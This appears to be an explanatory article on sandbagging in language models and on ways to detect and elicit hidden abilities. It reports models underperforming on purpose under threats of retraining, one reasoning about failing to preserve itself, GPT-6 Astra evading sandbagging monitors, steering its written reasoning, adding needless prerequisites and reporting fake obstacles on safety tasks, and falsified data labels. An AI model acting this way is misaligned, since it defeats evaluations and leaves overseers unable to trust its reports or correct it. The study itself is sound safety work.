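More explicit instructions did not make the small models better at avoiding the right answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, told two eight-billion-parameter Llama models to work out the right answer and then avoid it. One chose the ninth option, I, in 99.9% of cases and the other in 87.4%. They scored 9.9% and 12.8%, about what guessing would give. Both also chose I every time when the prompt contained only the answer format and no question. Perhaps the two-step instruction was too hard for models of this size.

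Cacioli suggests watching the positions rather than the score. If $p_i$ is the share of answers at position $i$, the normalised entropy

$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln 10}$$

is 1 when a model uses all ten positions equally, 0.30 when it splits its answers evenly between two, and 0 when it always chooses the same one. In the rotation experiment, the instruction to underperform lowered Llama-3-8B's entropy from 0.97 to 0.68, while Qwen, which ignored the instruction, stayed at 0.97.

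This method is easy to run and needs no access to the weights, but it is also easy to evade. In the third experiment, a vaguer instruction cut Llama-3-8B's score from 38.4% to 29.9% but left its entropy at 0.92, above Cacioli's cut-off of 0.90. The score was also far above chance, so both tests would have missed the loss of more than a fifth of the model's correct answers. In a small check for false alarms, entropy stayed above the cut-off in both Llama models for two harmless prompts that showed the answer options, but two prompts with no question produced the same letter every time. Cacioli warns that high-pressure prompts might also cause clustering without sandbagging, and that more capable models might choose which answers to avoid by their content, which would not produce this clustering.

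### Given a reason to do badly

Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in December 2024 that some frontier models underperformed on arithmetic when high scores would supposedly have consequences. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test on Mistral Large. The model worked as an agent that could open files. Before it reached the arithmetic questions, it read notes from a meeting in which developers planned to erase its knowledge of arithmetic and not deploy it if it scored above 5%. Its performance fell by 30%, even though its standing instructions were to perform to its full ability.

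According to the notes in the control condition, the model would not be deployed if it did too *poorly*. Both versions included a test and a threat, so distraction alone can't easily explain the difference.

Models' accuracy depends heavily on how the threat is worded. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) tested three models with the same kind of file-reading set-up. In the control, low scores would lead to the removal of abilities. A simple hand-written threat instead tied removal to scores above 50%. Chaudhary then had another language model repeatedly rewrite the threat to make it more persuasive, and kept the version that lowered the score most. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent under the control, the simple threat and the rewritten threat.

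| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.8 / 99.7 / 26.5 | 97.8 / 97.8 / 4.0 | 98.2 / 93.8 / 8.3 |
| GSM8K word problems | 94.7 / 94.5 / 17.5 | 93.2 / 93.8 / 39.8 | 96.0 / 93.7 / 23.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 80.3 / 80.8 / 57.3 | 81.8 / 78.8 / 68.2 | 73.5 / 72.2 / 33.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.2 / 86.6 / 86.6 | 82.9 / 87.8 / 54.9 | 86.6 / 86.0 / 0.0 |

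The simple threat changed almost nothing. An evaluator who had stopped there would have reported that these models don't respond to incentives, so a null result from one hand-written prompt is weak evidence. But the rewritten threats came from a search for the most damaging wording, so they don't show how the models would behave in an ordinary test.

The arithmetic questions were multiple choice, so the below-chance test applies to them. Even with ten options per question, random guessing would average 10% on 600 questions, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's 4.0% is nearly five standard deviations below that. If its answers were valid choices, it must have identified many of the right ones and avoided them. Cacioli looked for this pattern in smaller models and didn't find it.

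The models usually stated a plan to fail in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but they did not always carry it out. On 78% of the MMLU questions that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly in the control, it stated an intention to underperform and then gave the right answer. In one case it reasoned that it would choose B to preserve itself, then submitted A, which was correct. On arithmetic, this mismatch between stated intention and answer occurred in only about 4% to 8% of cases.

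Chaudhary argues that the models were protecting themselves rather than just doing as they were told. The evidence comes from 2,419 wrong answers to questions the models had got right in the control. Chaudhary replaced the reasoning behind each wrong answer with the same model's reasoning from the control. In 99.3% of cases, the reasoning behind the wrong answer had contained signs of sandbagging and replacing it restored the right answer.

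This is good evidence that the written reasoning led to the errors, but it doesn't show why the model underperformed. A model that took the file as a hint about what its developers wanted would write much the same plan, and replacing that plan with a correct solution would fix its answer too. The Mistral test comes closer to separating the two explanations, because the model was told to make a full effort and only the notes contained a reason to hold back.

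### Looking for it when nobody has asked

The simplest check is to ask the model, and it works badly. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports ordinary models' answers to eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B made three false confessions, one of them that its training had taught it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B made six, while Gemma 3 27B and both of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models made none. Taylor and colleagues, who built Cedar and Oak from Llama-3.3-70B, found that their underperforming models did not incriminate themselves more often than the harmless ones. A confession from one of these models could be left over from the original Llama.

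Developers therefore mostly read transcripts, or have another model read them. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a "lightweight" review of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. The sample included transcripts from the final model and two partly trained versions. The web page *Sandbagging* summarises a similar review for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of deliberate underperformance, such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Of these, 597 came from biology tests of a "helpful-only" version, which has little tendency to refuse. The ordinary version is more likely to refuse biology questions, and a refusal lowers the score even though the model isn't pretending to be unable to answer.

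If a reviewer finds no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate of sandbagging that the reviewer can recognise is probably below 0.3% on such tests. This estimate leaves out any sandbagging the reviewer would miss, and the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts after many hours of reading.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of Claude Opus 5's use inside the company had found no sandbagging. The finding appears in the model's system card, the document on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic was checking its own model, but the monitoring was sensitive enough to find other rare misbehaviour. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, it caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately. Sandbagging would be harder to detect, though,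 because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer and doesn't leave the record of forbidden actions that those attempts do.

According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model might not always mention sandbagging in its reasoning, but is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Chaudhary's results fit this view for older models, since only about three of the 2,419 wrong answers came without any written sign of a plan. The assumption is less safe for newer models.

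### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company told the model to underperform without being noticed, it did so and evaded even monitors built specifically to detect sandbagging. Each monitor was a second model that read Astra's reasoning, actions or both.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with a rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and Astra then answered correctly.

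OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so a monitor should still see the derivation when a problem requires a long one. But a model needs very little reasoning to give a wrong answer to a question it can already answer, and OpenAI reports that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The news outlet Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying of a covert attempt at sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it".

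These findings mostly concern what Astra can do when instructed. Two outside organisations looked at what it does without such instructions. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, had it help with AI safety research in a simulated AI company and found no instances of sabotage and very few refusals.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six simulated settings. In one, a research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was probably in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were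 not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra working oddly on their safety projects. Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

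To test the suspicion, the researchers built pairs of coding tasks that differed in whether they were framed as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Graders checked solutions against a hidden list of things a good solution should include. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which would make it about nine percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no gap.

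Nobody told Astra to do worse or gave it a reason to, which makes this look like real sandbagging, but it is much less clear that the underperformance was deliberate. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said around the time of the launch that he was very worried about sandbagging on safety tasks. He later wrote that the company had no evidence of a strategy, and that Astra may find these tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. That explanation fits well with the stronger effect of "be careful" and the brief ethical doubts that sometimes appeared in the reasoning. Covert half-refusal and strategic failure would both make the score understate what the model can do.

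The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage in the same model, perhaps because the simulated tasks didn't trigger the behaviour or because Astra recognised the simulation. Another possible reason is that the institute looked for instances of sabotage, whereas OpenAI's evaluation compared averages, and a fall from 16% to 10% might not be visible in any single transcript. If the graded items were independent, an evaluator would need nearly 500 of them under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Comparing matched tasks seems a better way to look for subtle underperformance than reading individual transcripts, as long as the evaluator can guess which framing matters.

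In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Its scores on some biology tests also fell slightly, which led thezvi to worry about sandbagging. A small drop could just as well be noise, a change in refusals or a side effect of training on something else, and there is no way to tell without a comparison like the one OpenAI made for safety research.

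### Fine-tuning as an estimate of the worst case

Training the model on the dangerous task before testing it lets a developer avoid some of this investigation. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the training also directly simulates what an outsider could do with them.

In 2025, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where misuse seemed most dangerous, and compared the result with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk in both areas. That comparison contributed to the decision to release the models.

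Such a score needs a safety margin, like any elicitation result, although developers often call it an upper bound. It is still a far better guide to the worst case than the released model's score. It also rules out refusal, the most common reason for a low score on a dangerous task.

Training Astra to try harder at safety research would be difficult, because such work is hard to demonstrate or grade. The matched tasks also let researchers estimate its ability without training it or determining its motives. If the tasks differ only in framing, Astra's 16% on the capabilities version is a lower bound on what it could do on the safety version.

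## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers who have a model's weights can read its activations, or alter the network slightly and see whether its answers improve. These methods are appealing when a model such as GPT-6 Astra can underperform without showing it in its written reasoning. They have brought out some hidden abilities, but a simple prompt or a little fine-tuning has often worked as well or better.

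### Probes, interventions and noise

A linear probe, the kind of classifier the auditors used, bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. If it predicts something well on new examples, the activations contain information about it in a simple form, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a model reads "23 + 34", and its activations hold 23 along one direction and 34 along another. A linear probe could add them and output 57 even if the network never did.

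If a model answers correctly after an activation intervention, such as the steering described earlier, its later layers can produce the answer from the changed activations. Whether the model already had the ability depends on what information the intervention added. Adding a vector that represents "blue" doesn't teach an image generator to draw, but a vector computed from the right answer to a question might supply that answer.

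In a weight-noise test, a researcher adds a small random number to each of a model's weights and repeats the same evaluation. Random numbers contain no information about mathematics or biology, so a large rise in the score suggests the model already had the ability. Even picking the best of 500 noisy copies adds at most nine bits of information, which is far too little to teach a subject.

### When a probe beats the model's own answer

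In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared what probes could read in four models (seven to nine billion parameters each) with the answers the models gave. The questions were about what a user's request requires, not what the model can do. They covered whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something, as a booking does.

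The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests. On 920 new ones, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The models themselves, prompted with the definitions and four examples, got all three right only 54% to 69% of the time.

The probe results don't by themselves show that the models contained the answers and failed to output them. The probes were trained on 1,600 examples, while the models were shown only four, and some of the labels follow conventions that nobody could guess. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user plans to book. A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences, trained on the same 1,600 requests, scored 86.0%. It beat Llama 3.1 8B's own answers by 18 points, compared with 26 points for the probe.

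The activations seem to contain information that word counts don't capture. On requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 58% to 62%, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. One such request included the fact that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables, and the question was how many cables the report listed. Answering it requires no check of live stock.

Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool. They also note that other prompts or further training might get the models to state the labels. Fine-tuning the models on the same 1,600 examples would make the comparison fairer. If the models then matched the probes, the original gap would mostly reflect a lack of training on the task.

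### When there is nothing to read

A probe can also miss a hidden tendency because the tendency isn't active when the probe is applied. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested lie-detecting probes on models trained to have hidden goals. For a model whose goal was to underperform at mathematics, the probes caught only 5% of lies at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest cases. They scored a lie higher than an honest statement 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

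A separate model, trained to answer questions about activations, ranked the cases better, at 80%, but caught only 6% of the lies at the same threshold. When the researchers put an example of the underperformance earlier in the conversation, the probes' figure rose from 63% to 93%, apparently because the goal had not been active enough before for the probes to detect it. But an auditor would have such an example only after catching the model underperforming.

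Sparse dictionaries have given similarly uncertain results. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues applied them to Cedar and Oak, the two underperforming models. In Cedar, one entry, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active during tests than in ordinary chats. But its strength was only weakly correlated with how much Cedar underperformed on each task. In the original, harmless Llama-3.3-70B, the most active entry on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, though the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor could easily have suspected the wrong model, and the researchers still disagreed about whether the dictionaries would have helped.

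### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared internal methods with prompting. They fine-tuned models to use a piece of information while denying they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an instruction encoded in its prompt, and a third answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

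The *logit lens* applies the network's final output step to activations from a middle layer. This lists the tokens the network would favour if it stopped at that layer. Researchers have also used sparse dictionaries.

On ordinary requests, where a good answer draws on the secret, both methods made the auditor's guesses more accurate in most settings. The same readings from the original models mostly didn't help, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping models and not just from the requests.

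Prompting did much better when the auditor asked for the secret outright. The researchers prefilled the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", or had it write the user's side of the conversation. These techniques raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal methods helped less, probably because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the activations during a refusal may contain no trace of the secret.

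At first, almost no method revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. The fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that one English token, and prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

Training data can make internal methods look more effective than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret, so reading them worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. Other models built for such tests could have the same flaw.

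These secrets are facts rather than skills, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden abilities. But prefilling also unlocked three of the four locked Mistral models discussed earlier, and evaluators should try it before more elaborate methods.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues proposed that a model's deliberate underperformance may be more fragile than the ability it hides. If so, a suitable amount of noise would disrupt the underperformance before it did much damage to the ability.

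The gated network from earlier shows how this could happen. Noise that moved $g$ from 0 to 0.5 would raise the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, while noise that moved $g$ to −0.5 would lower the probability to 0.04. A few random draws would probably include one that raises it.

The researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps and repeated this with five sets of random draws. They then divided the best score by the score without noise:

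$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}$$

The table gives some of their results. AI2 is a set of school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

| Model | Test | Reason for underperforming | φ when trying | φ when holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | Told to | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | Told to | 1.14 | 1.80 |
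| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | Told to | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | Told to | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Threat in a file | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the underperforming version in every case tested. A simple classifier given only the ratio told the two versions apart 96% of the time, even for models it had not been trained on.

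A high ratio does not always mean that a model has much hidden ability, though. A model that avoids right answers on a four-option test might score 5%. Noise that made it choose at random would raise its score to 25% and give a ratio of 5 without uncovering any knowledge. Random guessing can't explain the GSM8K results, because the model has to write out its answers on that test.

Mistral Large is the most interesting case because no one instructed it to underperform. Given the developers' notes described earlier, it solved about 67% of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30. If each problem had a two-thirds chance of success, a copy would solve all 30 by luck about five times in a million, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with 500 copies. The successful copies' reasoning also didn't mention the incentives in the notes. The noise may only have made the model ignore the notes,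 but either way the model already had the ability to solve the problems.

Later results were much weaker. Taylor and colleagues tried noise on their underperforming models after the audit and found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where a model held back and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The spreads, 0.116 and 0.076, were larger than the difference between the averages. If the ratios followed normal distributions, a task where the model held back would have a higher ratio than one where it performed well only about two times in three. Noise often helped the password-unlocked versions too, so a gain was not enough to tell deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to get the best out of a model.

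Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise did even worse on the locked Mistral models. With noise, the two password-locked models scored about 16% and the two circuit-broken models about 0%, while guessing would score 25%. The near-zero scores suggest that the noisy circuit-broken models had stopped giving valid answers. These results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the researchers chose the noise differently. Niyigaba and colleagues set it using 400 separate questions, whereas Tice and colleagues scored hundreds of noisy copies on the test questions and reported the best result.

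Fabien Roger, who also worked on the original noise experiments, describes a related failure in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*. He added noise to expert iteration, which might have produced more correct answers to train on, but found it "surprisingly ineffective". He suspected that a better algorithm could do much more.

Noise is still worth trying when an evaluator can grade answers but has no demonstrations. If the score rises well above chance on questions not used to choose the noise, that is good evidence of a hidden ability. A failure to improve is only weak evidence that the ability is absent, because random changes may damage an easily disrupted skill before they stop the model from suppressing it.

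### Switching off attention heads

An *attention head* is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a large model has hundreds or thousands. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for changes in how the heads work together when a model underperforms. They tested four models on the same 400 MMLU questions, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly.

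For each pair of heads, they measured how closely the activations varied together across the questions. Each head's output is a list of numbers, so they found several matching directions in the two lists, with correlations $\rho_r$, and combined them into one score:

$$S_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_r \ln\left(1-\rho_r^2\right)$$

A single correlation of 0.8 adds about 0.51 to the score, while one of 0.3 adds only about 0.05, so strong correlations count for much more. The researchers kept the strongest quarter of the links and sorted the heads into closely linked groups.

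In all four models and with all four sorting methods, heads had fewer links within their own groups when the models had an incentive to answer wrongly. The drop was between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, measured as a share of all the links a head could have. Rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by up to 0.24 points, not much less than the smallest drops. The pattern may also reflect the switch from the task of answering correctly to that of answering wrongly. A control with some other unusual instruction would help to settle this.

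The researchers then set the output of the most affected heads to zero at the last token of the prompt. This recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than zeroing random heads did on average, even when those heads came from the same layers. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. Zeroing a head doesn't supply answers, so the gains must come from abilities the models already had.

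How much the method improves on simpler ones depends on the model. The table shows MMLU accuracy, in percent, when models are prompted to underperform. "Trained heads" is a version of the method that uses correct demonstrations to adjust the chosen heads.

| Model | No change | Weight noise | Five worked examples | Five examples, heads off | SFT with a small adapter | Trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
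| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 19.4 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 56.5 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 56.1 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 40.7 | 20.0 | 47.1 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

In Llama, switching off heads added 27 points to the effect of worked examples, too much to plausibly be chance. In Qwen, it added only 3.5 points, and worked examples alone did better than the trained heads. In Mistral, worked examples lowered the score, and switching off heads didn't return it to its original level.

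The trained version replaces a head's output $z$ with

$$z' = g\,z + u\,(v^{\top}z),$$

where $g$ is a number and $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers that training can change. It starts with $g$ and $u$ at zero, which is the same as switching the head off. This is really a form of fine-tuning, so in principle it could teach the model something as well as elicit what it knows. Its average scores are only a little higher than those of ordinary SFT, but they are much more consistent. In Llama, its standard deviation across runs was 1.6 points, compared with 11.6 for SFT with an adapter.

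On the models with locks trained into their weights, switching off heads helped very little, adding at most 1.4 points to prefilling or worked examples. The trained heads did better, but on the password-locked base model they fell short of five worked examples alone. They compared best with other methods on the circuit-broken instruct model, where they reached 39% and SFT with an adapter reached 34%. That lead is small compared with the variation between runs.

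### Concepts that prompts reach later

Park and colleagues tested their image generators throughout training, so they could follow an ability from the moment it appeared. The training images included no small blue circles. From about 6,000 training steps, adding a vector for "blue" inside the network reliably produced one. Ordinary prompts began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

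The added vector could have supplied the colour, but not the ability to combine that colour with a small circle. The same intervention failed on earlier versions of the network, where it should have worked if the vector had contained the whole ability.

The researchers got the same early success without internal access. The prompts gave colours as numbers, and the researchers exaggerated them, for example by asking for a stronger blue, (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The exaggerated prompt doesn't explain how to draw a small blue circle, so the network already possessed the ability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.

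The researchers also took the component that processes the prompt from a fully trained generator and put it into versions from earlier in training. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions did. The later training therefore seems to have mainly taught the network to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

A more realistic test used photographs of celebrities, with no women in hats in the training data. Ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat still didn't work reliably after two million training steps, but internal interventions could produce such images from roughly 500,000 steps. Someone relying on ordinary prompts would have missed the ability for most of the training. However, these are small image generators, and a language model's users can try far more varied prompts.

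### What an intervention supplies

Changing a model's activations directly can produce behaviour that no prompt could. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites work by Mishra and colleagues in which steering moved activations to points that almost certainly no prompt would produce. An ability that appears only under such steering matters if someone has the weights, but a customer who can only send messages can't reach it.

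Steering can also be hard to distinguish from training. In another experiment cited there, Sinii and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train one steering vector for each layer. Those vectors could contain something learned in training, so calling the method "steering" doesn't show that the model already had the ability. A good check is to build the intervention in the same way for a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves as much, the intervention has probably taught it something.

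An intervention can also fail even when the ability is present. Le and colleagues could reconstruct the arrangement of activations seen in their circuit-broken model's unlocked state, but this recovered none of the hidden performance because the lock redirected the activations again every time the model ran. Activations can therefore look right to a researcher while later layers still don't produce the answer.

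Anyone who can make these changes can usually fine-tune the model instead. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its interventions need access to the weights, and that supervised fine-tuning already brings out the hidden ability when that access is available. Internal methods would be most valuable where nobody can write good demonstrations. But the trained heads need demonstrations too, and Le and colleagues' steering worked well only with examples of the model answering honestly. Weight noise needs neither kind of example, but it is the least reliable of the three methods.
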